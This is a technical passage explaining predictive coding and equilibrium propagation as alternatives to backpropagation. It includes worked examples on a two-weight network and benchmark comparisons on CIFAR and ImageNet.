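*Benchmarking Predictive Coding Networks* (Pinchetti, Qi and colleagues, 2024) explains the statistical meaning of this formula. If every activity follows a normal distribution around its prediction with a variance of 1, the activities with the lowest energy are the most probable.

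Training on one example takes four steps:

1. A forward pass sets every activity equal to its prediction, so all the errors are zero.
2. The output is clamped, meaning fixed at the target, which creates an error in the last layer.
3. In the inference phase, the hidden activities move in small steps that lower the energy. Without a nonlinearity, each step is Δhₗ = γ(Wₗ₊₁ᵀεₗ₊₁ − εₗ), where γ is the step size.
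4. Each weight changes by the learning rate times the error of the receiving unit times the activity of the sending unit.

With a nonlinearity, its slope enters as a further factor in steps 3 and 4.

In the two-weight network, the input is 1 and the output is clamped at 1, so only the hidden activity h can move. The energy is

E = ½(h − 0.5)² + ½(1 − 0.8h)²

The first term pulls h towards 0.5, the value that the input predicts. The second pulls it towards 1.25, the value that would produce the right output. The two pulls balance when 1.64h = 1.3, which gives h = 0.793. With a step size of 0.1, settling goes as follows:

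| Steps | Hidden activity | Hidden error | Output error | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.000 | 0.600 | 0.180 |
| 1 | 0.548 | 0.048 | 0.562 | 0.159 |
| 10 | 0.744 | 0.244 | 0.405 | 0.112 |
| 30 | 0.791 | 0.291 | 0.367 | 0.110 |
| Settled | 0.793 | 0.293 | 0.366 | 0.110 |

The weights then change in these proportions:

- change in w₁ = 0.293 × 1 = 0.293
- change in w₂ = 0.366 × 0.793 = 0.290

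Backpropagation gives 0.48 and 0.30. Both methods move each weight in the same direction, but predictive coding changes w₁ much less because settling has divided the mismatch between the two connections. With a learning rate of 0.1, predictive coding raises the output from 0.4 to 0.439, while backpropagation raises it to 0.455.

Innocenti shows that in linear networks, the settled energy equals the ordinary loss divided by a factor that depends on the weights. Here the factor is 1 + 0.8² = 1.64, so the settled energy is 0.18 / 1.64 = 0.110. Training w₂ also changes this factor, so the network follows a different slope than backpropagation does. Researchers have also studied the conditions under which the two agree, and some have argued that settling before learning is an advantage.

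Once trained, a predictive coding network gives the same output as an ordinary feedforward network with the same weights. Its output layer is no longer clamped to a target, so every activity can match its prediction exactly. The energy then falls to zero, and a single forward pass computes the settled state.

### Error neurons and backward weights

Each connection's weight change is local if the error is present at the receiving end, which requires neurons that represent errors. Casnici, Lefebvre and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerated Predictive Coding Networks via Direct Kolen–Pollack Feedback Alignment*, treat the errors as dedicated units, so every layer needs as many error units as activity units. In the two-weight network, one hidden neuron would hold 0.793 and another 0.293.

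Each error neuron must subtract the prediction from the activity of its own partner only, and send the result back only to that partner. There is little anatomical evidence for such one-to-one pairs in the cortex. The error neuron must also be able to represent negative values. For example, with a target of 0 instead of 1, the hidden activity would settle at 0.305, and its error would be −0.195.

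Weight transport is a problem here too. The hidden activity settles when its error (0.293) equals the output error times the backward weight (0.366 × 0.8). If the backward weight were −0.3, as in the feedback alignment example, the activity would settle at 0.263 and its error would be −0.237. Learning would then lower w₁, although the output is too small.

The circuit can learn matching forward and backward weights. The forward connection runs from the hidden neuron to the output's error neuron, and the backward connection links the same two neurons in reverse. The product of error and activity is therefore available at both connections, so a Hebbian rule can change both weights by the same amount. With a small decay added, this is Kolen-Pollack learning, which makes unequal weights converge. In *Relaxing the Constraints on Predictive Coding Models* (2020), Beren Millidge and colleagues gave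 small networks separate backward weights and imprecise error wiring, let Hebbian rules adjust both, and saw no noticeable loss of accuracy. The standard equations therefore assume exact symmetry for convenience, and predictive coding can work without it, at least in small networks.

The separate phases are harder to remove. The weights are supposed to change only after the activities have settled, so something must signal the end of the inference phase. Incremental predictive coding avoids this by updating weights and activities together at every step. In tests by Pinchetti and colleagues, it was the best variant on MNIST, but on Tiny ImageNet a five-layer network reached only 29.9% accuracy with it, compared with 41.3% for the standard method.

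Another problem is step 1 of the algorithm, which copies the predictions into the activities. Goemaere, Oliviers and colleagues (2025) note in *ePC* that this copying has no physical counterpart and that researchers do it because it speeds up simulations. These problems help explain why predictive coding met only two of the five criteria used by Lv and colleagues.

### Why depth is hard

Pinchetti and colleagues found that adding layers hurts predictive coding networks, though it usually helps networks trained with backpropagation. For each network, the table gives the accuracy of the best of their six predictive coding variants, followed by that of the better of two backpropagation baselines.

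| Network | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 5 layers | 89.5% / 89.4% | 46.4% / 44.9% |
| 7 layers | 88.4% / 89.9% | 41.2% / 46.1% |
| 9 layers | 87.2% / 90.0% | 41.6% / 45.7% |
| ResNet-18 | 70.4% / 93.2% | 16.0% / 58.0% |

The five-layer result on CIFAR-10 is far above the 56.1% that Lv and colleagues obtained on a small network, so that earlier comparison understates how well the method performs. Most of the best scores came from variants that move the output slightly towards or away from the target instead of clamping it to the target.

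One cause of the decline is that the error shrinks as it travels back through the layers. In the two-weight network, the hidden error after one step was 0.048, the step size of 0.1 times backpropagation's 0.48. Each further layer multiplies the first signal by the step size again. In a chain of nine hidden units and one output, with every weight set to 1, an input of 0.4 and a target of 1, the output error starts at 0.6. Once fully settled, the chain spreads this error evenly, leaving 0.06 at each of the ten units. But the signal takes nine steps to reach the first hidden unit, where it arrives as 0.6 × 0.1⁹, or 0.0000000006.

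Standard 32-bit arithmetic loses a change that small when adding it to an activity of 0.4. According to Goemaere and colleagues, typical step sizes of 0.01 to 0.1 push the signal below the computer's numerical precision within four to eight layers. In their simulations of a 20-layer network, the signal stalled for longer at each successive layer.

If the simulation stops before the signal reaches the early layers, they learn nothing and act as random filters. The later layers can still learn to classify what comes through, as in the feedback alignment networks that did no better than their frozen copies. Goemaere and colleagues also suspect that only difficult or mislabelled examples may produce errors large enough to reach the early layers, so different layers would effectively train on different data.

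In a three-layer network, Pinchetti and colleagues found that the energy was well balanced across layers with a step size of 1, whereas with a step size of 0.01 the first hidden layer had about a millionth as much energy as the last. But accuracy was much worse with the larger step size, so increasing it does not solve the problem.

The other cause is that settling becomes ill-conditioned, meaning that the energy is very steep in some directions and almost flat in others. In the chain, moving neighbouring units in opposite directions creates large errors, while moving all the units gently together barely changes the energy. The steep directions limit the step size, since steps above about 0.5 make the activities swing ever more widely, and with such small steps the activities settle slowly along the flat directions. The ratio of the steepest curvature to the flattest, called the condition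 number, is about 40 for a chain of nine hidden units and about 4,050 for a chain of 99. With a step size of 0.1, the slowest part of the settling comes within 1% of its final value after 26 steps in the two-weight network, about 470 in the chain of nine and about 47,000 in the chain of 99.

In *μPC*, Innocenti, Achour and Buckley (2025) measured the same effect in realistic networks. The condition number grew with width, training and especially depth, and was extreme in networks with shortcut connections. An adaptive optimiser did not help. They also warn that activities can still be far from settled when they have nearly stopped changing, so a common test of convergence is unreliable.

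Researchers disagree about whether these are problems of predictive coding or only of simulating it. Goemaere and colleagues blame digital computers and expect a physical circuit to settle almost at once, whatever its depth. Innocenti and colleagues argue that the poor conditioning doesn't depend on the hardware. The chain partly supports both views. A physical version would not lose small signals to rounding, but its slowest mode would still take about a hundred times longer to settle with 99 hidden units than with nine.

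### Rescaling the layers

μPC, the method that Innocenti and colleagues propose, starts from a different weakness of deep networks, which is that activity can vanish or explode during the first forward pass. In a residual network, each layer adds its own output to the activity it received. If the two are about equally large and unrelated, the squared activity doubles at every layer, and 128 layers multiply it by about 3 × 10³⁸. Backpropagation networks usually avoid this by normalising the activities. Normalisation sits badly with settling, because it keeps resetting the activities that the energy is trying to move.

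μPC instead multiplies each hidden layer's contribution by a fixed number, 1/√(NL), where N is the width of the layer and L the number of layers. (The weights start larger than usual, which uses up the factor of N.) Each layer then adds only 1/128 to the squared activity, so 128 layers multiply it by (1 + 1/128)¹²⁸, or about 2.7.

With this change, networks of up to 128 layers trained stably. They reached about 98% accuracy on MNIST after five passes through the data and about 89% on Fashion-MNIST after fewer than 15. Step sizes tuned on an eight-layer network also worked for 128 layers, which greatly reduces the tuning needed for deep networks.

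These results show that very deep predictive coding networks can learn, but not that they benefit from their depth. In tests by Pinchetti and colleagues, a network with three hidden layers also reached 98% on MNIST. μPC also leaves the conditioning as poor as before. It seems to work because the rescaled forward pass starts the activities close to where they will settle. Some settling is still necessary, since accuracy fell with depth when the networks took only one settling step.

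*On the Infinite Width and Depth Limits of Predictive Coding Networks* (Innocenti, Achour and Bogacz, 2026) extended the theory behind the rescaling. It showed that the output of a standard linear network explodes during training as the layers get wider, and tested stable scalings on convolutional networks and transformers. *Can We Scale Predictive Coding?* (Innocenti, 2026) still describes competitive training on large datasets as an open challenge.

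### Optimising the errors

Goemaere and colleagues remove the fading altogether by changing what moves during the inference phase. In their error-based version, ePC, the computer adjusts the errors and works out the activities from them:

1. Start with every hidden error at zero.
2. Run a forward pass, adding each layer's error to its prediction to get its activity.
3. Compute the loss at the output, and use backpropagation to find how it changes with each error.
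4. Move every error a small step in the direction that lowers the energy, and return to step 2.
5. After enough rounds, change the weights by the usual local rule.

In the chain of nine hidden units, every error receives the full output error of 0.6 in the first round. With a step size of 0.1, each moves straight to its settled value of 0.06. This step size happens to suit the chain exactly, and other networks need several rounds. ePC settles to the same state as the standard method, and on a 20-layer linear network it did so more than 100 times faster.

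| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard predictive coding | 53.7% | 22.8% |
| ePC | 92.2% | 69.5% |
| Backpropagation | 92.4% | 71.5% |

The table shows the better of each method's results with two loss functions. Goemaere and colleagues found the standard method unstable in their experiments and took its results from the earlier benchmark.

ePC loses the biological plausibility that made predictive coding attractive as a model of the brain, because every round of settling includes a full backward pass. Goemaere and colleagues present it as a fast way to simulate circuits that would settle through local computation. But the settings that worked best in their experiments consistently made the method approximate backpropagation. A physical circuit would settle fully, so ePC's high accuracy under those settings is weak evidence of how well such a circuit would learn.

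### Schedules and stored predictions

In *Towards the Training of Deeper Predictive Coding Neural Networks*, Qi, Forasassi and colleagues (2025) keep the activities as the variables being updated and adjust the strength of the errors over time. They borrow the idea of precision from neuroscience, where it refers to how much weight the brain gives to an error. Most predictive coding networks set precision to 1 everywhere.

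Their "spiking" schedule raises a layer's precision for a single step, when the signal from the output first reaches it. The precision at that step is 1 divided by the step size, which exactly cancels the shrinkage. With a step size of 0.1, the precision is 10, and the hidden activity of the two-weight network moves by 0.48 instead of 0.048. A "decaying" schedule also gives each layer its highest precision when the signal arrives, but then reduces it exponentially.

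They found a second problem in the weight changes. Settling can move the activities far from their forward-pass values, but the trained network makes its predictions from forward-pass values. Their "forward update" therefore measures each error against the prediction from the original forward pass. In the two-weight network, this makes the output error used for learning 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 instead of 0.366.

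Combining the forward update with the spiking schedule brings the method very close to backpropagation. Just after the spike, the hidden error is 0.48, and the change in w₂ is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, the same two numbers that backpropagation produces. Further settling slowly pulls the hidden activity back towards 0.793. This closeness probably explains much of the method's accuracy on Tiny ImageNet with a 15-layer network:

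| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard predictive coding | 22.9% |
| Spiking schedule only | 18.0% |
| Forward update only | 28.6% |
| Both | 53.0% |
| Backpropagation | 53.2% |

All the predictive coding networks in this table also used a modified form of batch normalisation, which rescales activities using averages over many images. Neither change helped much on its own, and the spiking schedule alone was worse than no schedule.

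The repairs weaken the case that predictive coding is biologically plausible. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that storing the original predictions until the weights change makes the method less plausible. The spiking schedule also needs a clock, since each layer must raise its precision at a step determined by its distance from the output. The 2026 conference version of *Towards the Training of Deeper Predictive Coding Neural Networks* adds neurons to residual networks to delay the signal in the shortcut connections, so that it doesn't arrive before the signal on the main path.

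### Direct feedback

Another way to shorten the path is to send the output error straight to every hidden layer, as DFA does. Casnici and colleagues combine this with predictive coding. After the forward pass, direct feedback connections carry the output error to each layer, where it is used to make a preliminary change to the forward weights. The activities still match the old weights, so every layer now has a prediction error. The network can then settle and make its usual weight changes without waiting for a signal to pass back layer by layer. The feedback connections also learn, using the direct Kolen-Pollack rule.

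With only one settling step, the method matched or exceeded standard predictive coding in networks of up to nine layers, including on Tiny ImageNet. But standard predictive coding is a weak baseline at that depth. The method also still has the weight transport problem, because its settling equation uses exact copies of the forward weights. In tests by Lin and colleagues, a much deeper network performed worse with direct Kolen-Pollack learning alone than with plain DFA, so the nine-layer results may not hold for deeper networks. *Error Highways* (2026) applies a similar idea to very deep networks, using feedback paths that skip layers.

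### Tiny ImageNet

Tiny ImageNet has been the usual test of how far predictive coding scales. *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation* (Kerjan, Høier and Scellier, 2026) summarizes earlier results, listing top-1 errors of 58.85% for Pinchetti and colleagues and 44.69% for Qi and colleagues. This 14-point improvement somewhat overstates the progress, because the 58.85% comes from a seven-layer network, while the best network in the same benchmark had five layers and an error of 53.60%.

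| Source | Network | Predictive coding, top-1 error | Backpropagation, top-1 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinchetti and colleagues | 5 layers | 53.60% | 55.10% |
| Pinchetti and colleagues | 7 layers | 58.85% | 53.92% |
| Qi and colleagues, 2025 version | 15 layers | 46.96% | 46.79% |
| Qi and colleagues, as listed by Kerjan and colleagues | – | 44.69% | – |

The figure of 44.69% probably comes from the later version of the work by Qi and colleagues, which added residual networks.

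Kerjan and colleagues got the largest result so far by changing the training method. They used equilibrium propagation to train a ten-layer predictive coding network on full-size ImageNet, and its accuracy was close to backpropagation's.

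## Equilibrium propagation

Equilibrium propagation obtains a gradient by letting a network settle twice, once on its own and once with its outputs pulled weakly towards the target. Each weight then changes according to the difference between the two settled states. Standard predictive coding instead fixes the outputs at the target. The advantage of a weak pull is that the weight changes provably approach the true gradient as the pull gets weaker. The method works for any network that settles to a stationary point of an energy function, including predictive coding networks.

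### Contrastive Hebbian learning

The comparison of two settled states is older than equilibrium propagation. John Hopfield first used it to improve memory networks that had no hidden units, and it reappeared in the learning rule for Boltzmann machines, which are networks of randomly firing units. Movellan (1991), in *Contrastive Hebbian Learning in the Continuous Hopfield Model*, showed that it works in any continuous Hopfield network. In such a network, the units have graded activities, every connection runs both ways with the same strength, and the activities settle to a minimum of an energy function. Without a nonlinearity, the energy is

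E = ½ Σ uᵢ² − Σ wᵢⱼuᵢuⱼ

where uᵢ is the activity of unit i and the second sum runs over connected pairs. The first term keeps activities small, and the second lowers the energy when strongly connected units are active together.

Contrastive Hebbian learning has two phases, which Scellier's thesis, *A deep learning theory for neural networks grounded in physics* (2021), describes as follows:

1. In the free phase, the input stays fixed while the hidden and output units settle. Each connection then weakens in proportion to the product of the two activities it joins.
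2. In the clamped phase, the outputs are also fixed, at their targets, and the hidden units settle again. Each connection then strengthens in proportion to the new product.

The total change is

Δw = η(x⁺y⁺ − x⁻y⁻)

where the plus signs mark the clamped state and the minus signs the free state. The rule uses only the activities at the two ends of a connection, so it is local per connection, although it needs them at two different times. Unlike plain Hebbian learning, it also responds to errors. If the network already gives the right output, clamping changes nothing and the two products cancel.

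In a Hopfield version of the two-weight network, the output feeds back to the hidden unit, which raises the free activities from 0.5 and 0.4 to 1.389 and 1.111. The output is now above its target of 1. Clamping it at 1 lowers the hidden activity to 1.3. The change in w₁ is proportional to 1.3 − 1.389 = −0.089, and the change in w₂ to 1.3 × 1 − 1.389 × 1.111 = −0.243. Both weights decrease, which lowers the output.

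Movellan proved that the rule reduces the energy of the clamped state minus the energy of the free state. Without hidden units, this difference is a proper measure of error. With hidden units, the energy can have several minima, and the two phases may settle in different ones. The difference can then become negative, and learning usually deteriorates. Movellan saw training create an unwanted second minimum even in a network with one input, one hidden unit and one output. Training worked best when the free phase came first and the clamped phase started from the activities it had reached. Learning was then about as fast as with backpropagation, but the network sometimes jumped to another minimum and temporarily lost what it had learned.

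### From clamping to nudging

Scellier and Bengio (2017), in *Equilibrium Propagation*, replaced the clamp with a nudge. They defined a cost C, such as half the squared difference between output and target, and added a small multiple of it to the energy:

F = E + βC

When the nudging strength β is zero, the network settles to its free state. A small positive β weakly pushes the outputs, and the network settles nearby at a slightly lower loss. The disturbance spreads from the outputs back into the hidden layers through the same dynamics that produced the answer, so the network needs no separate circuit for errors. A weak enough nudge keeps the two states near the same minimum, which avoids the problem Movellan found.

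Each weight then changes by

Δw = −(η/β) × (∂E/∂w in the nudged state − ∂E/∂w in the free state)

where ∂E/∂w is the slope of the energy when the weight changes and the activities stay put. In a Hopfield network, this slope is minus the product of the two activities, so the formula becomes the contrastive Hebbian rule divided by β.

### Why the difference gives the gradient

Equilibrium propagation relies on the theorem that the difference between the two slopes, divided by β, approaches the gradient of the cost as β approaches zero. The 2016 preprint of *Equilibrium Propagation* contains a short proof. Let G be the value of F once the network has settled. G depends only on the weights and β.

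1. Raise β slightly. This changes G in two ways, because the cost counts for more and because the settled activities move. The movement has no first-order effect, since at a settled state F is flat with respect to the activities. The slope of G with respect to β is therefore just C, the cost of the settled state.
2. Change a weight w slightly. The activities move again, and again this has no first-order effect. The slope of G with respect to w is therefore ∂E/∂w, measured at the settled state.
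3. Differentiate the first slope with respect to w and the second with respect to β. For a smooth function, the order of differentiation makes no difference, so the results are equal:

dC/dw = d(∂E/∂w)/dβ

At β = 0, the left side is the gradient of the cost of the network's own answer, and it accounts for every indirect effect of the weight on the output. The right side is the rate at which a quantity at the connection changes as the nudge begins. Comparing the two settled states gives an estimate of this rate.

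The proof holds for networks with or without layers, but it requires the activities to settle exactly and the settled state to vary smoothly with the weights and β.

### The estimate in the two-weight network

With the squared-error energy of predictive coding, the total energy of the two-weight network is

F = ½(h − 0.5)² + ½(o − 0.8h)² + ½β(o − 1)²

where h is the hidden activity and o the output. In the free state, h is 0.5, o is 0.4 and both prediction errors are zero. The slopes of the energy with respect to the weights are therefore zero too, and only the nudged state contributes to the estimate.

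When the nudged network has settled, the output's prediction error is β(1 − o) and the hidden unit's error is 0.8 times as large. Solving these equations gives a hidden error of 0.48β/(1 + 1.64β). Dividing by β and reversing the sign gives the estimated gradient for w₁:

−0.48/(1 + 1.64β)

This approaches backpropagation's −0.48 as β shrinks.

| Nudging strength | Hidden activity | Output | Estimate for w₁ | Estimate for w₂ |
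|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.541 | 0.485 | −0.412 | −0.279 |
| 0.01 | 0.505 | 0.410 | −0.472 | −0.298 |
| −0.1 | 0.443 | 0.282 | −0.574 | −0.318 |
| Average of 0.1 and −0.1 | – | – | −0.493 | −0.298 |
| Backpropagation | – | – | −0.480 | −0.300 |

A negative strength pushes the output away from the target. The pull underestimates the gradient and the push overestimates it, so averaging the two estimates cancels most of the error. Laborieux, Ernoult and colleagues introduced this centred version in *Scaling Equilibrium Propagation to Deep ConvNets* (2021). At a strength of 0.1, it reduces the error for w₁ from 14% to 3%. Halving the strength roughly halves the error of a single pull, but quarters the error of the centred version.

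A very weak nudge would make the centred version unnecessary, but its effect is hard to measure. At a strength of 0.01, the hidden activity moves by less than 0.005, and rounding in a simulation or noise in a circuit could hide smaller movements. If the nudge is too strongly negative, below about −0.61 in this example, the total energy has no minimum and the activities never settle.

*Energy-Based Learning Algorithms for Analog Computing* (Scellier, Ernoult and colleagues, 2023) showed that with a fixed nudge the method follows the exact gradient of a function slightly different from the true cost. This function is a lower bound on the true cost with a pull and an upper bound with a push. In the example, the true cost is 0.18, the pull gives 0.155 and the push gives 0.215. Only training with a push limits how large the true cost can be, because it lowers an upper bound.

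This may explain a result from the same study, which trained convolutional Hopfield networks with seven contrastive methods. All seven did well on MNIST. On most of the harder datasets, methods that pushed the outputs away from the target clearly beat those that pulled them closer. Centred equilibrium propagation did best on the three hardest, which included CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

### Choosing the cost

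The proof doesn't assume a particular formula for C, so nudging can minimise any differentiable function of the settled state. For classification, engineers usually prefer cross-entropy to squared error. Cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct class.

Full clamping leaves no such choice, because the network's own energy function determines the objective, which is the difference between the clamped-phase and free-phase energies. In a predictive coding network, the free-phase energy is zero, so the objective is the settled energy from the previous section.

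Partial clamping moves the outputs a fraction β of the way to the target and holds them there, which resembles nudging but gives a different result. In the two-weight network, its estimate for w₁ is −0.293, the true gradient divided by 1.64, however small β is, because the output stays fixed while the hidden activity settles. With several outputs, this factor differs between them and changes with the weights, so the updates can point in a different direction from the gradient. Kerjan and colleagues note that partial clamping does not, in general, minimise any objective function, even when β is infinitely small.

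They compared these methods on a five-layer predictive coding network. On CIFAR-100, the choice of method made little difference. On ImageNet shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels, nudging with cross-entropy was clearly better than clamping or than nudging with squared error, unless the network used only pulls. The table gives top-1 error rates, first for centred equilibrium propagation and then for backpropagation.

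| Cost | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet, 32 × 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 7.8% / 8.0% | 30.1% / 30.1% | 70.8% / 70.7% |
| Cross-entropy | 9.7% / 9.5% | 34.7% / 34.2% | 60.0% / 59.8% |

Changing the cost function shifted the error by 2 to 11 points, while changing the learning method shifted it by at most half a point. Squared error did better than cross-entropy on the two smaller datasets, so the advantage of nudging is that it lets researchers choose the cost function that suits the dataset.

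### Hopfield networks with more layers

Scellier and Bengio tested their method on MNIST, using Hopfield networks with one to three hidden layers. The networks learned the training images perfectly and had test errors of 2–3%. Each layer needed its own learning rate, which the theory does not predict. In the deepest network, the rates ranged from 0.128 near the input to 0.002 at the output. Scellier and Bengio suspected this was because the activities had not settled precisely enough.

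By 2023, Scellier and colleagues had reached 90.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a convolutional Hopfield network. *Scaling Equilibrium Propagation to Deeper Neural Network Architectures* (E P and Srinivasan, 2025) added shortcut connections, an activation function limited to values between 0 and 6, and more varied alterations of the training images. The resulting network, Hopfield-Resnet13, reached 93.92%. It has 13 sets of weights, but four belong to shortcuts, so the main path has nine layers.

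| Network | Dataset | Equilibrium propagation | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 layers | CIFAR-10 | 92.84% | 92.11% |
| Hopfield-Resnet13 | CIFAR-10 | 93.92% | 93.78% |
| 5 layers | CIFAR-100 | 70.78% | 72.54% |
| Hopfield-Resnet13 | CIFAR-100 | 71.05% | 75.12% |

The backpropagation figures come from feedforward versions of the same designs. On CIFAR-10, the two methods perform about equally well. On CIFAR-100, the larger network gained 2.6 points over the smaller one with backpropagation but only 0.3 with equilibrium propagation, so the Hopfield network benefited little from its extra depth. Its later layers also had many weights close to zero, which E P and Srinivasan suggest could explain why. Without the shortcuts, the loss barely fell.

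### Full-size ImageNet

These results don't show whether the learning method or the Hopfield network limits performance. In June 2026, Kerjan and colleagues separated these two factors by applying equilibrium propagation to predictive coding networks, which have exact feedforward counterparts that backpropagation can train.

Their main network had eight convolutional layers and two fully connected ones. They trained it on full-size ImageNet for 50 passes through the data, using cross-entropy and a nudging strength of 0.05.

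| Training method | Top-1 error | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium propagation, centred | 33.81% | 13.23% |
| Equilibrium propagation, random pull or push | 34.73% | 14.02% |
| Backpropagation | 32.35% | 12.20% |

This was the first full-size ImageNet result for either predictive coding or equilibrium propagation. Its top-1 accuracy of 66.2% is well above the 51.6% that Gong and colleagues reached with a forward-forward network, although the two networks differ. A version with shortcut connections had almost the same gap to backpropagation, with an error of 33.92% against 32.40%. The theorem guarantees equality only for an infinitely weak nudge and exact settling, so a small gap is unsurprising.

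To settle the activities, the experimenters used a step size of 1, at least ten times the usual one, and updated the even-numbered and odd-numbered layers in turn. This avoided much of the fading of the error signal that occurs in deep predictive coding networks. The signal crossed two layers per round, and ten rounds were enough. In the five-layer network, accuracy hardly changed as the nudging strength varied from 0.0002 to 0.1.

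The result is strong evidence that equilibrium propagation can train an ordinary image network on a large dataset, but weaker evidence that it can train the much deeper networks now in use. Even with backpropagation, this network reached only 67.6% accuracy, compared with 76.0% for the 50-layer network in the tests by Hua and colleagues. Kerjan and colleagues expect deep residual networks with batch normalisation to perform better but take much longer to settle.

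The method did not save computation either. Centred training took 18 days on one graphics processor (GPU) and the random version took 10 days, compared with 36 hours for backpropagation. A physical circuit might settle much faster than a simulation, but Kerjan and colleagues say it is unclear whether hardware could run this kind of network efficiently.

They also found that the nudged state often had a higher total energy than the free state from which settling began, which adds to this doubt. The theorem allows this, because it requires only a stationary point, not a minimum. But a device that can only lower its energy could not get from the free state to a higher-energy one, so it would settle somewhere else.

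Equilibrium propagation can also train networks that generate images. Earlier generators of this kind had not gone beyond the scale of MNIST, and *PotentialEP* (Gower, 2026) trained the first one on CIFAR-10. In Gower's model, an image forms by moving downhill on a learned energy landscape, and training has to correct the landscape's slope. Ordinary equilibrium propagation cannot do this directly, because its loss must depend on where the network settles. Gower therefore added a term that acts like a spring between the image and a fixed point. The spring's stretch at rest gives the slope, so the loss can depend on where the network settles.

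On CIFAR-10, the generator scored 3.64 on the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones (lower is better). Backpropagation scored 3.54, so the two methods were again close, though this was in simulation and on small images.

### Symmetric connections

Hopfield networks need the same connection strength in both directions, which Scellier and Bengio call a "troubling issue" from a biological perspective. The proof depends on this symmetry because it differentiates a single function, the total energy, in two orders. If the strengths differ, such a function may not exist.

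Montanari and colleagues point out that Dale's law makes any network with both excitatory and inhibitory neurons asymmetric. If an excitatory neuron and an inhibitory neuron connect to each other, one connection is positive and the other negative. Scellier and Bengio hoped that learning might produce enough symmetry, since networks trained to reconstruct their inputs often develop it even when nothing enforces it. They also suggested that a unit in the model might stand for a group of neurons rather than a single one.

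Predictive coding networks instead require matching connections between activity neurons and error neurons. Small networks can learn this match, but the ImageNet result relied on connections that matched from the start.

### Two phases

A synapse that compares two states must store the first until the second arrives. *Two-State Dynamical Synapses as a Physical Substrate for Equilibrium Propagation* (2026) proposes a synapse with an additional internal state that, when the network settles, takes on and stores the value needed for the update.

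Scellier and Bengio proposed a way to avoid storing the first state. Suppose a weight changes continuously in proportion to the sum of two terms, each being one neuron's activity times the rate of change of the other's. The total change during the nudged phase then equals the difference between the two products. Such a rule can reproduce the pattern of spike-timing-dependent plasticity. But learning must be active only during the nudged phase, so the synapse still needs a signal indicating which phase the network is in. A regular rhythm could in principle provide this signal, and *Contrastive learning and neural oscillations* (1991), by Pierre Baldi and Fernando Pineda, offered a conjecture about the function of certain brain oscillations.

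The centred version is harder to reconcile with biology because it requires both a pull towards the right answer and a push away from it. Predictive coding networks can learn from a single nudged state, since their errors are zero in the free state and contribute nothing to the weight change. Choosing a pull or a push at random for each example reduced top-1 accuracy on ImageNet by only 0.9 points. However, the sign of the weight change must then match the direction of the nudge, which requires a broadcast signal. Always pushing would remove the need for this signal, and it worked about as well as the centred method on the small version of ImageNet. But a brain that learned this way would have to move its output away from the right answer every time.

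### Long settling

In Scellier and Bengio's simulations, the free phase took 20 steps with one hidden layer, 100 with two and 500 with three. The nudged phase took only 4 to 8 steps, because the activities only had to start moving in the right direction, without finishing settling. Hopfield-Resnet13 used 120 free steps and 50 steps for each of its two nudges, and training took more than 30 hours on one GPU.

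Some Hopfield networks never settle. Innocenti shows that in a two-weight network without a nonlinearity, the energy has no minimum when the second weight exceeds 1. The hidden and output units then keep increasing each other's activity. Backpropagation trained the original two-weight network to weights of about 0.91 and 1.10, so its solution would be unstable in the Hopfield version. Limiting the activities prevents unbounded growth, which is one reason Hopfield networks use activation functions with a maximum value.

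The input also has to stay constant while the network settles. This is easy with a photograph, but a brain's input keeps changing. Scellier and Bengio left open the problem of how to learn from changing inputs.

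## What it means for a rule to approximate backpropagation

Equilibrium propagation approaches backpropagation's weight changes as the nudge gets weaker. This is one precise sense in which a rule can approximate backpropagation, but researchers also use the phrase more loosely. Four claims are worth keeping apart:

- Equal in a limit. The rule's weight changes approach backpropagation's as some quantity, such as the nudging strength, shrinks to zero.
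- Equal under an added assumption. The changes match exactly if something extra holds, for example that the backward weights copy the forward ones.
- Correlated with the gradient. The changes overlap with backpropagation's enough that a very small step reduces the loss.
- Similar in accuracy. Networks trained with the two methods score about equally well on a test.

A rule that equals backpropagation will also correlate with the gradient and reach similar accuracy, but a rule can do either without equaling backpropagation. In the two-weight network with a feedback weight of −0.3, feedback alignment's first update had a cosine of 0.02 with backpropagation's. The cosine turned negative almost immediately, and the loss rose to 0.98 before it fell. SoftHebb came within four points of backpropagation's accuracy on CIFAR-10, although its hidden layers had no information about the loss.

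| Family | Equal to backpropagation? | Correlated with the gradient? | Accuracy next to backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hebbian rules | no | no guarantee | close on CIFAR-10, less than half on ImageNet |
| Forward-forward | no, each layer follows the gradient of its own loss | no guarantee | close on CIFAR-10, half on ImageNet with eight layers |
| Feedback alignment | only if the backward weights come to match the forward ones | often, after some training | close on MNIST, far behind in deep convolutional networks |
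| Predictive coding | in a limit, or exactly with changes to the algorithm | usually | close with five layers, far behind in deeper networks |
| Equilibrium propagation | in the limit of a weak nudge | almost perfectly with a weak nudge | within 1.5 points on ImageNet with ten layers |

Correlation with the gradient may be easy to achieve. In *Heterosynaptic Circuits Are Universal Gradient Machines*, Ziyin, Chuang and Poggio (2025) studied rules that multiply two signals reaching a neuron by different routes, a class that includes backpropagation and feedback alignment. They proved that once one set of weights is stable, the teaching signal equals the gradient multiplied by a matrix and by a number that may be positive or negative. If that number has the right sign at every neuron, the circuit learns. In their simulations, alignment with the gradient also emerged in randomly connected networks,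 and they conclude that gradient computation "may be extremely easy and common in nature". But the matrix can rotate the gradient by almost 90°, so these results support only the claim that the teaching signal correlates with the gradient.

### When predictive coding matches backpropagation

Predictive coding has the most proofs of equivalence to backpropagation, but its standard version is not equivalent. In the two-weight network, it changes the weights in proportion to 0.293 and 0.290, while backpropagation gives 0.48 and 0.30. The two updates point about 13° apart, and longer settling wouldn't bring them closer because the predictive coding values are already fully settled.

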